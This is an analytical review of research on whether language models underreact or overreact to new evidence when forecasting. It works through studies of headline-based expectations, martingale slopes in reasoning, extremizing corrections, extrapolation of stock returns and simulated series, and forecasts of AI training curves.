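| Error-on-revision regression | Two successive forecasts and the outcome per question | Underreaction (positive) or overreaction (negative) | A mixture of the two that cancels; errors in forecasts that never change |
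| Martingale slope | Two successive forecasts per question, with varied starting points; no outcomes | Beliefs that harden (positive) or retreat toward the middle (negative) | A drift that is the same at every starting point; a proportional misreaction to balanced news |
| Movement against uncertainty reduction | Two or more successive probabilities per question; no outcomes | Too much change of mind (movement larger) or too little (movement smaller) | Any fault in a revision that starts from 50%; a proportional misreaction to balanced news |

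## The case that language models update too little

There are two plausible reasons to expect language models to underreact to news, though both are conjectures. A model forms its general expectations from an enormous amount of training text. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this text acts as an anchor, so a short news item in the prompt shifts the model's forecast less than it should. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, think this training makes models cautious, so that they might answer 60% where 85% is right.

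### Economic expectations from newspaper headlines

The idea goes back to the first months after ChatGPT's release. In *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations*, Bybee (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 about 300 randomly chosen *Wall Street Journal* headlines for each month from 1984 to 2021. He asked whether each piece of news would increase or decrease a quantity such as consumer prices or GDP, with "uncertain" as a third option. For example, GPT-3.5 predicted that a 1989 agreement on access to Japan's mobile phone market would raise US share prices and lower US unemployment. For each period, Bybee computed a balance, (increases − decreases) / (increases + decreases), which runs from −1 to 1.

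Bybee compared this balance with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey run by the Philadelphia Federal Reserve. The balance rose and fell with the professionals' forecast revisions (pooled correlation 0.26). It also predicted their errors, as outcomes tended to exceed the professionals' forecasts after headlines that GPT-3.5 classified as pointing up (pooled correlation 0.14, about 2.4 standard errors from zero). Bybee concluded that the model's expectations underreact in the same way as the professionals' forecasts.

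However, that regression tests the professionals' errors. GPT-3.5 never forecast a number, so it had no errors to test. The balance is the W in the regression of errors on known information, and a positive coefficient suggests that the professionals gave recent news too little weight. A model that interpreted every headline perfectly would produce the same result. GPT-3.5 also had no earlier forecast to revise, because it saw each headline alone. Chaudhry (2025), in a discussion of *The Ghost in the Machine* (the paper's later title), asked what the model's prior was and how far each signal moved it. One of his suggestions was to give the model irrelevant headlines, such as celebrity gossip, and see what it predicted.

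Leakage could also contribute to the correlation. GPT-3.5's training data ran to September 2021, so the model may have known what happened after many of the headlines. In *The Ghost in the Machine* (2023), Bybee argues that such knowledge would make the expectations more rational and so work against the findings. That doesn't hold for this regression, since a model that knew the outcomes could predict the professionals' errors very well. Another of Bybee's checks, which regressed the balance on both the professionals' revisions and the eventual outcomes, is more reassuring. The coefficient was 0.25 on the revisions and only 0.02 on the outcomes.

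The model's stock market expectations looked more like overreaction. They were higher after a year of good returns, and higher expectations tended to precede lower returns. In Chicago Booth's *In its expectations economy, AI is surprisingly human*, Bybee explains that the model did not seem to account for the fact that good news should already be in today's price. The study is an important early use of these tests on a language model, but it doesn't establish that the model underreacted.

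### Forecasts before and after the news

A direct test needs two forecasts from the same model, one without the news and one with it. Yuan and colleagues built such a test, called EvolveCast, from 203 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probabilities into a community forecast. Each question had at least 100 individual forecasts and first appeared after October 2023, which the researchers hoped was late enough to avoid the models' training data. When someone posted a new comment on a question, they searched for articles from the preceding week and kept the one most similar to the comment. They dated the first forecast to the day the question opened. For the second, they added the article's headline and used the date the article was published.

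The models were three small versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and a non-reasoning counterpart of each. Yuan and colleagues labelled every change in a forecast as up, down or still. The models' changes had the same label as the community's in 21% to 35% of cases, while random guessing among the three labels would match in 33%. On average, the models were also farther from the community forecast after the news than before it. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the updates were often inconsistent or overly conservative. When they asked the models directly which way the news should move the forecast, agreement rose to 49% for the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, and the two larger reasoning models were strongly biased towards answering "still".

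The size of the shortfall is harder to establish. The paper describes a model moving 5 points where people moved 15, but this is an illustration, not a result. The typical gap between a model's change and the community's (the square root of the average squared gap) was about 15 to 17 points. Squaring removes the sign, so a model that moved 16 points too far would score the same as one that moved 16 points too little. A claim of underreaction requires the average ratio of the models' movement to the community's, which Yuan and colleagues do not report.

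Some of the disagreement may come from the measurements. For the models' stated probabilities, any change counted as a movement. A community forecast that rose from 55% to 56% was therefore "up", while a model had to move a full step on a ten-step scale to register at all. Yuan and colleagues also rescaled the community's probability P with the formula

h = 1 / (1 + e^(−log₂ 2P))

On this scale, a rise from 50% to 90% counts as 20 points, and a fall from 50% to 10% counts as 41 points. They define P as the probability the community gave to the correct outcome, but the models estimated the probability of yes. If they applied that definition literally, the two probabilities would move in opposite directions on every question that resolved no.

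The community also had more information than the model. Its forecast reflected everything that happened between the two dates, while the model saw one headline, so even a rational model would often change its forecast less. Yuan and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the models all the collected headlines in order. Agreement then fell from 35% to 32% for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and from 34% to 30% for the 8-billion one. Both changed their forecasts more often when the community had not changed its own, which looks more like confusion than excessive caution.

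*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes that studies of this kind do not control whether the news should raise or lower a forecast, and that one article may mix several events. Models can look much more responsive when researchers do control the evidence. In an experiment reported in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), a model estimated a patient's risk of needing a ventilator within 24 hours. Signs of improvement lowered the estimate by an average of 11.7 points when they were subtle, 18.7 when moderate and 25.6 when strong. The estimate moved in the right direction in 87% to 92% of cases. These figures are evidence that a few lines of text can shift a model's estimate, though the changes might still have been too small.

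There is also some evidence that stronger models update too little. According to *The forecast that won't update*, a summary of Goel and colleagues' FutureSim, models forecasting 330 questions showed "marked inertia", mostly staying close to their first predictions as three months of dated news arrived. This is consistent with underreaction, but a forecast should stay about the same if little relevant news arrives, so the interpretation depends on how much change the articles justified.

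### Whether people are a good yardstick

Matching the Metaculus community would not prove that a model is rational, because people may underreact too. Nordhaus found signs of underreaction in economic forecasts, as did Coibion and Gorodnichenko. Bianchi's *Belief Distortions and Macroeconomic Fluctuations* reports large distortions even among professional forecasters, who gave their own beliefs too much weight relative to public information.

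This objection applies more to a model that updates as much as people do than to one that updates less. Suppose the news warrants a change of 20 points, and people change their forecasts by 12 points while the model changes its forecast by 5. The model has made 42% of the human change but only 25% of the warranted one, so comparing it with people understates how much it underreacts. But if people overreact, a model that updates less than they do may be right.

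*Is Metaculus slow to update?* examines about 1,000 yes-or-no questions and reports that a change in the Metaculus community forecast one day tended to precede a change in the opposite direction. This doesn't suggest a slow crowd, whose forecasts would tend to keep moving in the same direction. The reversals could be overreaction or just noise in the community median.

Small revisions aren't necessarily a fault either. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) found that people who updated in small increments were better forecasters. Scientific American describes an experiment in which about half the participants received an hour of training. They then made smaller, more frequent updates than the others, and their forecasts were more accurate. A small response to one headline may therefore be good practice if the forecaster keeps responding to later ones.

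Yuan and colleagues used people as the standard because comparing a single forecast with the outcome can favour a reckless answer. If the news justifies 60% and the event happens, a model that answered 100% scores better than one that answered 60%. Over many such questions the reckless model scores worse, because 40% of the events don't happen. The error-on-revision regression relies on this averaging and needs no human forecasts. The partial adjuster in the earlier example needed about 130 independent questions for a clear result, so 203 might be enough to detect an equally strong fault when the news is equally strong.

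### Beliefs that harden during reasoning

He and colleagues looked for predictable updates in a setting with no fresh news. They had six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reason about three types of problem:

- forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket;
- opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against them;
- whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews.

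Each model either wrote out its reasoning (chain of thought) or debated a copy of itself. It did this with no special prompt, with a prompt to think critically, and with a prompt to stick to its initial view. This gave 108 martingale slopes, each based on more than 100 questions.

| Domain | Mean slope, chain of thought | Positive slopes, chain of thought | Statistically significant slopes, debate |
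|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.10 | 18 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Paper review | 0.057 | 15 of 18 | 11 of 18 |

He and colleagues report a mean slope of 0.086 for chain of thought on paper reviews, but that matches the average of the slopes' absolute values. The table lists the slopes with their original signs.

The slopes are for a single step of reasoning. At a slope of 0.037, beliefs of 80% and 20% would move about 2 points farther apart in one step. If the slope stayed the same for five steps, the gap would grow from 60 points to 72. The effect on forecasting questions is modest but fairly consistent for chain of thought, but in debate, 12 of the 18 forecasting slopes were negative.

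The prompt to stick to the initial view should be the most likely to produce entrenchment, so it is a useful check on the score. With chain of thought on forecasting questions, it raised the average slope to 0.062, from 0.031 with no special prompt. On paper reviews, however, it produced all three of the negative chain-of-thought slopes, including −0.149 for DeepSeek V3, so the score does not reliably detect entrenchment in that domain.

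### What a positive slope can mean

Whether these slopes reveal a fault depends on how reasoning should change a belief when no new evidence arrives. An ideal reasoner would draw every conclusion from its information at once, so further thought would change nothing. Real forecasters learn by thinking. Someone asked whether 17 × 24 is more than 400 might say 55%, then calculate 408 and move to 100%. The calculation affects the belief as new evidence would. But a good first impression already accounts for what further thought might reveal, so the martingale property still applies. Across all the questions where a forecaster's first impression is 80%, further thought should raise some beliefs and lower others, but the average should stay at 80%.

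This rule is about the average change, not how often beliefs move each way. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2023) argues that a forecast away from 50% should be expected to move in the direction it already leans. Once the outcome is known, a sound forecast of 90% rises to 100% nine times out of ten and falls to 0% the other time, so one fall of 90 points cancels nine rises of 10 points. The martingale slope accounts for the size of each change, so this skew does not explain the positive slopes. Random error in the judge's scores does not explain them either, because it would tend to make the slope negative.

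The positive slopes therefore look like real departures from the martingale property, but we can't tell from them whether the opening or the closing belief was wrong. Suppose a model opens at 80% or 20% and closes at 90% or 10%, respectively. Its martingale slope is 0.2/0.6 = 0.33, whatever the right probabilities are. If 80% and 20% were right, reasoning made the model overconfident, and an upward revision of 10 points leaves an average error of −10 points. He and colleagues call this entrenchment, but a negative error after an upward revision is overreaction. If 95% and 5% were right, the opening belief was too close to 50% and reasoning only partly corrected it. The same upward revision then leaves an average error of +5 points, which is underreaction.

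Very little hedging is needed to produce the slopes that He and colleagues found. If the belief after one step is right, a slope of 0.037 requires the model to open at 78.9% when the right figure is 80%, and the r/ChangeMyView slope requires it to open at about 77%. Hedged openings also seem likely with this method, because the judge takes the opening belief from the start of the output, where a model may still be setting out considerations.

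Accuracy data from He and colleagues provide some evidence against the hedging explanation. With chain of thought on forecasting questions, models with slopes near zero had Brier scores slightly better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Models with slopes of about 0.04 scored worse than 0.25. If reasoning were only removing excess caution, the models that sharpened their beliefs more should not have scored worse.

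This evidence is limited because it compares different combinations of model and prompt rather than the same forecasts before and after reasoning. He and colleagues also used the absolute value of the slope, so beliefs that moved toward the middle counted the same as beliefs that became more extreme. They acknowledge that the study does not demonstrate the link for paper reviews and suggest that noisy acceptance decisions are the reason. A better test would compare the Brier scores of the opening and closing beliefs on the same questions. Better scores for the closing beliefs would support the hedging explanation.

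Neither explanation shows how models respond to news. He et al. studied only internal reasoning and leave new external evidence to future work. A model with entrenched beliefs might well dismiss a contrary article, but He et al. did not test this.

### Forecasts pulled toward the middle

AIA Forecaster, a system built at Bridgewater AIA Labs, provides the best evidence that language models' forecasts are too close to 50%. Ten copies of a model, usually OpenAI's o3, each search the news and estimate a probability. A supervising model then searches again to resolve their disagreements, and a formula moves the result away from 50%. Alur and colleagues added the formula because they found this bias in models' forecasts.

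The two examples of hedging are not very convincing. In one, o3 gave a 60% chance that an index of corporate bonds would rise over a month, after noting that it does so about 61% of the time. In the other, o3 gave a 97% chance that César Cielo's world record for the 50-metre freestyle would survive for a month, although it put the chance for a random week above 99%. That month included the Paris Olympics, so some extra caution was reasonable. Both events also happened, and choosing only events that happened would make any forecaster look too cautious.

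The effect of the formula is stronger evidence. It is a form of Platt scaling, which multiplies the log odds of a forecast by a constant, a:

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a · log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the original forecast and p′ is the corrected one. The log odds are zero at 50%, so a forecast of 50% does not change. If a is above 1, every other forecast moves further from 50%. Researchers often fit a to past forecasts and outcomes. Alur and colleagues instead fixed it at √3 (about 1.73), a value from theoretical work on combining forecasts, to avoid tailoring it to their benchmarks. This changes 60% to 67%, 80% to 92% and 95% to 99.4%.

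Bayes' rule explains why this formula can correct hedging. In log odds, the rule adds the strength of the evidence to the prior belief. A forecaster that starts at 50% and counts its evidence at only 58% of its true strength will report 58% of the correct log odds. Multiplying the reported log odds by about 1.73 corrects them. Hedging and underreacting to evidence are the same mistake when the prior is 50%, but they differ when it is not. For example, if an event has a base rate of 5% and the forecaster says 10% without any news, the forecast is too close to 50%, but the forecaster has not underreacted to evidence.

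On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, the correction improved the Brier score of the averaged forecasts by about 6%, from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Fitting the constant to the same benchmark, leaving out each question in turn, gave 0.1071. Fitting it to a different set of questions gave 0.1104, so part of the gain depends on choosing a suitable constant. Forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80% improved most. The formula worsens forecasts on the wrong side of 50% by pushing them further the wrong way. Alur and colleagues also tried changing the prompt, but this was largely ineffective.

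Some of this gain may come from correcting an effect of averaging rather than errors in the models' own forecasts. Suppose two well-calibrated forecasters start at 50%, and each then sees independent evidence that justifies 80%. Together, their evidence justifies 94%, but the average of their forecasts is still 80%. Combined human forecasts also need correction. When Alur and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the median forecasts of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, the best constant was 1.72, compared with 2.27 for AIA Forecaster. The higher figure may reflect extra caution in the models.

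Hedging also seems to depend on the task. *Hearsay or Fact?* cites work by Kamath and colleagues (2026), who asked people and reasoning models for probabilities from 0 to 100. The models rarely gave mid-range values and tended toward 0 or 100.

Alur and colleagues also tested whether AIA Forecaster's forecasts add anything to market prices. They made 1,610 forecasts on 322 prediction-market questions and found the weighted average of forecast and price that best fitted the outcomes. The system's Brier score was 0.126 and the market's was 0.111, but the combination scored 0.106, with about a third of the weight on the system. So if the system is 10 points above the market, the best estimate is about 3 points above the market price. The system's forecasts help predict the market's errors. The price also helps predict the system's errors, but this is a fault in the system only if it could see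 the price.

On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, however, combining the system's forecasts with the market price scored slightly worse than the system alone, at 0.079 against 0.075. The best fit put 87% of the weight on the system. The 0.075 matches the score of a version that already had the market price in its prompt, which would explain why adding the price again did not help. In both tests the weights had to add up to 100%, so the results cannot show whether the combined forecasts were still too close to 50%.

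## The case that language models react too much

Most of the evidence for underreaction comes from tests in which nobody knew exactly how far the news should have moved the forecast. Researchers can know this if they generate the data themselves. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* reports such an experiment, in which a language model overreacted at every setting. The researchers suggest that models learn to overreact from financial journalism, analysts' reports and investment forums, where people constantly extend recent trends. The people who rate models' answers may reinforce the habit. This explanation is a conjecture, like the theories about caution.

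A forecast can be too high after good news for several reasons. Suppose a shop's sales have risen for three months and then jump in the latest week. One owner reads too much into the jump and raises the forecast too far, and would also have cut it too far after a bad week. This is overreaction to news, which the error-on-revision regression tests for. Another owner assumes that the three-month rise will continue. This is extrapolation, which can be tested by checking whether past growth predicts the error. A third owner is an optimist who forecasts too high after good and bad weeks alike, so the average error is negative. A forecaster can extrapolate or be optimistic without ever revising a forecast, so neither fault on its own shows overreaction, though people often cite both as evidence of it.

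### Simulated series with a known right answer

The model in the experiment was Qwen3-32B, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. Each series followed the rule

xₜ = ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here ε is a random shock with a standard deviation of 20, and ρ is the persistence, the share of each value that carries over to the next. At ρ = 0 every value is a fresh draw, so the best forecast is always 0. At ρ = 1 shocks never fade, so the best forecast is the latest value.

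The model forecast each value twice, first from two periods ahead and then from one. The researchers collected 1,248 revisions at each of six levels of persistence and ran the error-on-revision regression on each set. The table gives the slopes, along with the slope for a forecaster that always repeats the latest value.

| Persistence (ρ) | Unmodified model | With a warning about extrapolation | Always repeating the latest value | After fine-tuning |
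|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | −0.456 | −0.438 | −0.50 | −0.073 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.344 | −0.40 | −0.059 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.286 | −0.30 | −0.068 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.224 | −0.20 | −0.045 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.155 | −0.10 | −0.003 |
| 1.0 | −0.260 | −0.150 | 0 | −0.027 |

All six slopes for the unmodified model are more than ten standard errors below zero. They are steepest where the latest value is least useful for predicting the next one. Afrouzi and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023 among about 207 people who forecast such series from a graph. Telling the model that it was "a sophisticated rational investor" made almost no difference. Defining extrapolation bias and telling the model to avoid it helped more, but every slope stayed clearly negative.

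Much of this pattern could come from staying too close to the latest value. A forecaster that always repeats the latest value makes an error of xₜ₊₁ − xₜ after a revision of xₜ − xₜ₋₁. Regressing the error on the revision then gives a slope of −(1 − ρ)/2, which is close to the model's slope when persistence is low. At ρ = 0, where the right forecast is constant, the model's forecasts had a standard deviation of 18.9, nearly the same as that of the series, which is also consistent with staying close to the latest value.

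At ρ = 1, however, repeating the latest value is rational, so it does not explain the slope of −0.260. The model may have extended the latest movement as if it were a trend. Arbitrary variation in its answers could also produce a negative slope, because anything that raises the latest forecast raises the revision and lowers the error by the same amount.

The wording of the question may have encouraged the model to stay near the latest value. The researchers asked for changes instead of levels, to mimic how people reading a graph start from its last point. If ρ = 0 and the latest value is 30, the right answer is a change of −30, and a cautious model that answers −10 is forecasting 20. The test counts this as overreaction to the latest value, although it looks much like excessive caution. The experiment therefore shows that the forecasts gave the latest value too much weight, but not that the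 model would do the same if asked for the level.

### How much of the bias fine-tuning removed

The researchers then trained the model on about 30,000 examples from new series, each paired with the rational forecast. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained a small set of added ones, usually less than 1% of the total. The training cost a few hundred dollars.

On series the model had not seen, the slopes shrank by 81% to 99%, and none of the six differed significantly from zero. All six were still negative, though, and at ρ = 0 the 95% interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.02, so some overreaction may remain. The one-period forecasts also came to vary about as much as rational forecasts would. At ρ = 0.6, the standard deviation of the model's forecasts fell from 24.9 to 14.8, compared with 15 for rational forecasts.

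At ρ = 0 the right answer is always 0. The fine-tuned model's one-period forecasts averaged 0.2, but its two-period forecasts averaged 6.0, with a median of 10.1. Anyone who knew this could have predicted that the model would revise its forecasts down by about 6 on average, which violates the martingale property. The error-on-revision test does not detect this fault because it uses only the error of the later, one-period forecast, which was nearly right.

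The test series also followed the same rule as the training series, with the same average and shock size. The results are good evidence that a model can learn to forecast this kind of series properly, but they provide little information about how it would respond to a news article.

### Recent stock returns

Stock returns are a harder test because nobody knows the rational forecast. Researchers can still compare the weight a model puts on past returns with the weight that would have best predicted later returns.

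In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) compared people's stock rankings with those of GPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI has since replaced several times. They used 1,283 contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten stocks by the return they expected over the following week. GPT-4o saw each stock's returns for the last 12 weeks, without names or dates, and ranked the stocks itself. It gave the latest week more than ten times the weight of the week before, while people gave it about three times the weight. Actual returns tended to reverse, so the stocks that GPT-4o ranked highly later did slightly worse.

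Memory of the outcomes does not seem to explain this. Chen and colleagues built similar contests from before and after GPT-4o's training cutoff, and the model put much the same weight on recent returns in both. The weights also barely changed when the researchers relabelled the same numbers as changes in companies' cash flows, which suggests the model treated many kinds of number sequence this way. Their most effective prompt, which asked GPT-4o to reflect on a well-known paper about investors' expectations and rewrite its instructions accordingly, cut the excess weight by about 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro made similar forecasts for the market as a whole, but they are old models too.

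*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* reports the same fault in Qwen3-32B. The researchers gave it 12 months of returns for companies in the S&P 500 share index and asked for the next month's return, which produced 51,724 forecasts for 2016 to 2024. An extra percentage point of return in the latest month raised the forecast by 0.394 points, while the actual return fell by 0.048 points. In a regression of errors on known information, the coefficient on last month's return is therefore

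−0.048 − 0.394 = −0.442

The forecasts contained a large, predictable error. When one stock returned 10 points more than another in one month, its forecast error the next month was about 4.4 points lower.

Both studies show that the models gave a known number too much weight, which is a failure of efficiency. Neither observed a model revising a forecast, because each forecast concerned a new week or month. The latest return is both the newest information and part of the trend, so the regressions cannot fully separate overreaction from extrapolation. But the weights fall so steeply for earlier periods that the models seem to have responded mainly to the latest return, and less to a long run of good or bad ones.

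Fine-tuning on actual returns from 2001 to 2011 reversed the bias. In the test years, the forecasts' coefficient on the latest month's return went from 0.394 to −0.120. The researchers describe this as a correction, but the coefficient for actual returns was −0.048, so the tuned model expected reversals about two and a half times as strong as those that occurred. Its forecasts were also still much too spread out. Regressing outcomes on forecasts gave a slope of 0.136, while a rational forecaster's slope would be 1. This was an improvement on the slope of −0.074 before tuning, when higher forecasts went with lower returns.

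Tuning stopped the model's heavy extrapolation but made its forecasts too optimistic on average. The untuned model's forecasts averaged 1.1% a month, the same as the average actual return, while the tuned model's averaged 2.9%.

GPT-4o was too optimistic about stock returns in a separate experiment. Chen and colleagues gave it up to ten years of monthly returns for each of 500 randomly chosen combinations of stock and month. Its average forecast was 2.0%, compared with a historical average of 1.38% and an actual return of 1.12%. This may be partly because it avoided forecasting negative returns. The result is a mean error, which doesn't measure whether GPT-4o responds too strongly to news.

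### Choosing laboratory experiments

The biochemical study by Akke and colleagues is closer to what people usually mean by updating, where a forecaster with relevant knowledge receives new evidence step by step. It also used more recent models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7.

The models searched for the best option in seven datasets of completed experiments, which covered proteins, chemical reactions, self-assembling peptides, materials for solar cells and metal catalysts. For a reaction, a model might choose a base, a solvent and a temperature. In each search, the model proposed ten batches of three to ten experiments and saw the results of each batch before proposing the next. To vary how much prior knowledge the models could use, Akke and colleagues wrote three versions of each problem. One gave the full chemical details, another replaced most of the names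 with generic labels, and the third disguised the options as things like cars, birds and trees.

The researchers measured beliefs in two ways. A second model, GPT-5-mini, read the reasoning and estimated the probability that each ingredient or setting belonged to the best combination. They also inferred beliefs from actions, by counting how often each option appeared in a batch and mixing those frequencies with a uniform distribution over all the options. The two measures correlated at 0.76. They left the catalyst dataset out of the belief analysis because its options were mixtures of metals, so beliefs about single ingredients made little sense.

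Random error in measured beliefs can make even a rational forecaster appear to overreact, so Akke and colleagues corrected for it. After the correction, beliefs still moved more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and the martingale slope was still negative, at every step and in all three versions of the problem. The first update moved beliefs about three times as far as later updates, which Akke and colleagues describe as better calibrated. But the first results should move beliefs the most, so the threefold difference is not itself a sign of overreaction.

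This finding is compatible with the positive martingale slopes that He and colleagues found, because their models reasoned without new evidence, while these models received new data at every step. It is evidence against the idea that strong prior knowledge makes a model ignore data, since the models overreacted similarly with and without the chemical details.

The main doubt is whether the two measures capture what a model believes. In one case a model wrote that it should probably choose 0.1 or 0.153, and the judge gave 0.153 a probability of 45%. But the model had stated what it planned to test, which may differ from what it thought was best. About 92% of the reasoning traces mentioned exploration. A researcher who tests one option to learn about it, then moves on to another, has not necessarily changed their mind about either. Both measures could record this as a change in belief, so their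 agreement is limited evidence that they measure belief correctly.

The judge may also have made the beliefs look too confident. When Akke and colleagues compared the judge's probabilities with the full experimental results, they found clear overconfidence but could not tell whether it came from the models or the judge. If a judge turns every mild preference into a strong one, beliefs will appear to move too far and then move back. The correction would not remove a consistent exaggeration, because it assumes that errors are random and unrelated from one step to the next. The study is the best evidence of overreaction to new data in recent models, but asking the models directly for their probabilities would have made it stronger.

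### Growth that suddenly stops

Overreaction may not fade as models improve. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, on quantities that grow faster and faster and may then collapse. Better models did worse on these quantities.

Merrill and colleagues showed language models 60 days of rising infections from each of 50 simulated epidemics, as unlabelled numbers, and asked for forecasts up to 210 days ahead. Each forecast gave five points of a probability distribution, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. They scored the whole distribution with the continuous ranked probability score, whose penalty keeps growing with the size of the miss. The rank correlation between the models' general ability and their accuracy was −0.62, meaning that more able models tended to forecast worse. The correlation was +0.61 on series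 that grew in a straight line before a similar fall, so a crash alone did not put the more able models at a disadvantage.

More capable models raised their 90th percentile to follow accelerating growth but left their 10th percentile about where it was. When growth stopped, the high upper estimates led to very large errors. In one forecast of Brazilian inflation in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6's response mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but its median was about seven million times the eventual figure.

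Merrill and colleagues also compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the simulated epidemics, this training increased the error at least tenfold on 41% of series for the 70-billion-parameter model and 63% for the 405-billion-parameter model. The training included people's ratings, and its effect here was the opposite of the previous section's conjecture that training on such ratings makes models cautious.

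These results concern extrapolation, since each model forecast a series once and had nothing to revise. They should still be interpreted carefully, because growth was certain to stop or reverse in most of the series. Every simulated epidemic ended in a public-health intervention, and the researchers chose their COVID-19, house-price and hyperinflation data because growth had stopped or reversed. The models could not infer this from unlabelled numbers. A weak model that misses exponential growth will score well on such a sample, even though it would score badly if growth continued. When Merrill and colleagues named the country and start date of each COVID-19 series, the better models were again more accurate, but similar information made no difference for hyperinflation.

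They avoided this kind of selection by using US measles records from 1928 to 1962, which gave 1,339 combinations of state and season. More capable models were better two weeks ahead (rank correlation +0.64) and worse 16 weeks ahead (−0.42). But the typical 16-week forecast predicted too little growth. Only 21% of outcomes fell below the models' 90th percentile, where 90% should have, and only 10% fell below their median. By this measure, the upper estimates of more capable models were closer to correct. Their poor scores came from occasionally extrapolating far too high, which gave some models an average penalty above 100,000 cases, compared with about 400 for the best model.

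### Progress that does not come

The most recent of these studies, *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), tests how models forecast AI research. The researchers collected progress curves from AI agents that work on a research or programming task for hours and keep their best result so far. Each curve rises in steps, with long flat stretches in between. They cut each curve off after 5% to 20% of the agent's budget and asked models to forecast the rest.

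In just over 100 cases per model, the best score never improved after the cut. GPT-5.6 Sol still forecast a noticeable gain in 81% of these cases, Claude Opus 5 in 85% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 68%. LC-PFN, a statistical model for extending learning curves, did so in 25%.

Because the researchers picked the cases by their outcome, these percentages can make even a good forecaster look too hopeful. Language models predict gains more often than LC-PFN does, but the comparison doesn't show which of the two predicts gains about as often as they happen.

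The cases where the score improved offer a fairer test. The best score so far can't get worse, so a forecast of a gain has a larger error than a forecast of no change only if it predicts more than twice the actual gain. On AlgoTune, a set of tasks where each agent had a one-dollar budget, the typical errors of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were about 1.9 times those of a no-change forecast, so the models must often have predicted far too large a gain. On two other sets of tasks, their errors were 25% to 44% smaller than those of the no-change forecast, and over eight sets combined they were neither clearly better nor clearly worse. The models were too optimistic on some tasks but not on others. Because these are single forecasts of curves that had already risen, they can't show whether the models were optimistic in general or were extending earlier gains.

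The main part of the study covers 682 real training runs of language models. A forecaster gets the first 20% of a run and its settings, description and code, then predicts the rest. The strongest models did well. On smooth curves of training loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, GPT-5.6 Sol's forecast errors were 66% smaller than those of a no-change forecast, compared with 62% smaller for LC-PFN.

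Zhao and colleagues also asked for forecasts from the curve alone, so the same model's forecasts can be compared with and without the extra information. The extra information had the largest effect on about 50 runs from the Open-R1 project, which train on the same data several times. Claude Opus 5 predicted 0.67 times the actual decline in loss when given only the curve, and 2.71 times when given the full information. Nearly all its explanations in the second case mentioned memorisation or overfitting.

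In one of these runs, the loss ended at 0.526. Claude Opus 5 forecast 0.535 from the curve and 0.210 with the full information. The revision was −0.325 and the remaining error was +0.316, so almost the entire revision was a mistake. This is overreaction in the strict sense, because the model had the right information and changed its forecast much too far in response.

GPT-5.6 Sol received the same information about the Open-R1 runs and adjusted its forecast in the same direction, but it underreacted. Its predicted decline rose from 0.51 to 0.66 times the actual decline. Both results come from a single project. On 96 fine-tuning runs from another project, the extra information made little difference to Claude Opus 5's accuracy.

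Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol's response to clearer news in a controlled experiment. They trained 72 small models and, in half of them, froze some of the parameters after the part of the training curve that GPT-5.6 Sol could see. Without a description of this change, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted almost no difference in final loss between the two groups (0.001). With the description, it predicted that freezing would add 0.098 to the loss. Freezing actually added 0.116, so the description moved the forecast about 84% of the way to the correct figure.

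## The case that the strongest models are close to rational

GPT-5.6 Sol's response to the news about frozen parameters was close to rational, with little underreaction or overreaction. Other evidence that strong models make few predictable errors comes from artificial series, simulated markets and contests against expert human forecasters.

### How much weight the latest value gets

*Behavioral Economics of AI* reports an experiment similar to the one in which Qwen3-32B overreacted. It used the same shock size and six levels of persistence, but the results for the largest models were different. The researchers showed each model the values as a graph and asked for five rounds of forecasts on 100 series at each level of persistence.

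They then regressed the model's forecasts on the latest value:

F = c + ρ̂ˢxₜ + u

F is the forecast for s periods ahead, and ρ̂ is the perceived persistence, the value of ρ that the forecasts imply. A rational forecaster has ρ̂ = ρ. For example, if ρ is 0.4 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast for the next period is 20. A forecast of 30 implies a perceived persistence of 0.6.

When forecasting one period ahead, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the true persistence at every level. Three smaller models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, overestimated persistence, especially when it was low, as people do. All six models date from 2023 or 2024, so current models might do better or worse.

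Random variation in a model's answers pushes the error-on-revision slope below zero but doesn't bias ρ̂. The ρ̂ test is therefore a fairer test of how a model uses the latest value. It is also more lenient, because a forecaster with wildly erratic answers would pass if it gave the latest value the right weight on average.

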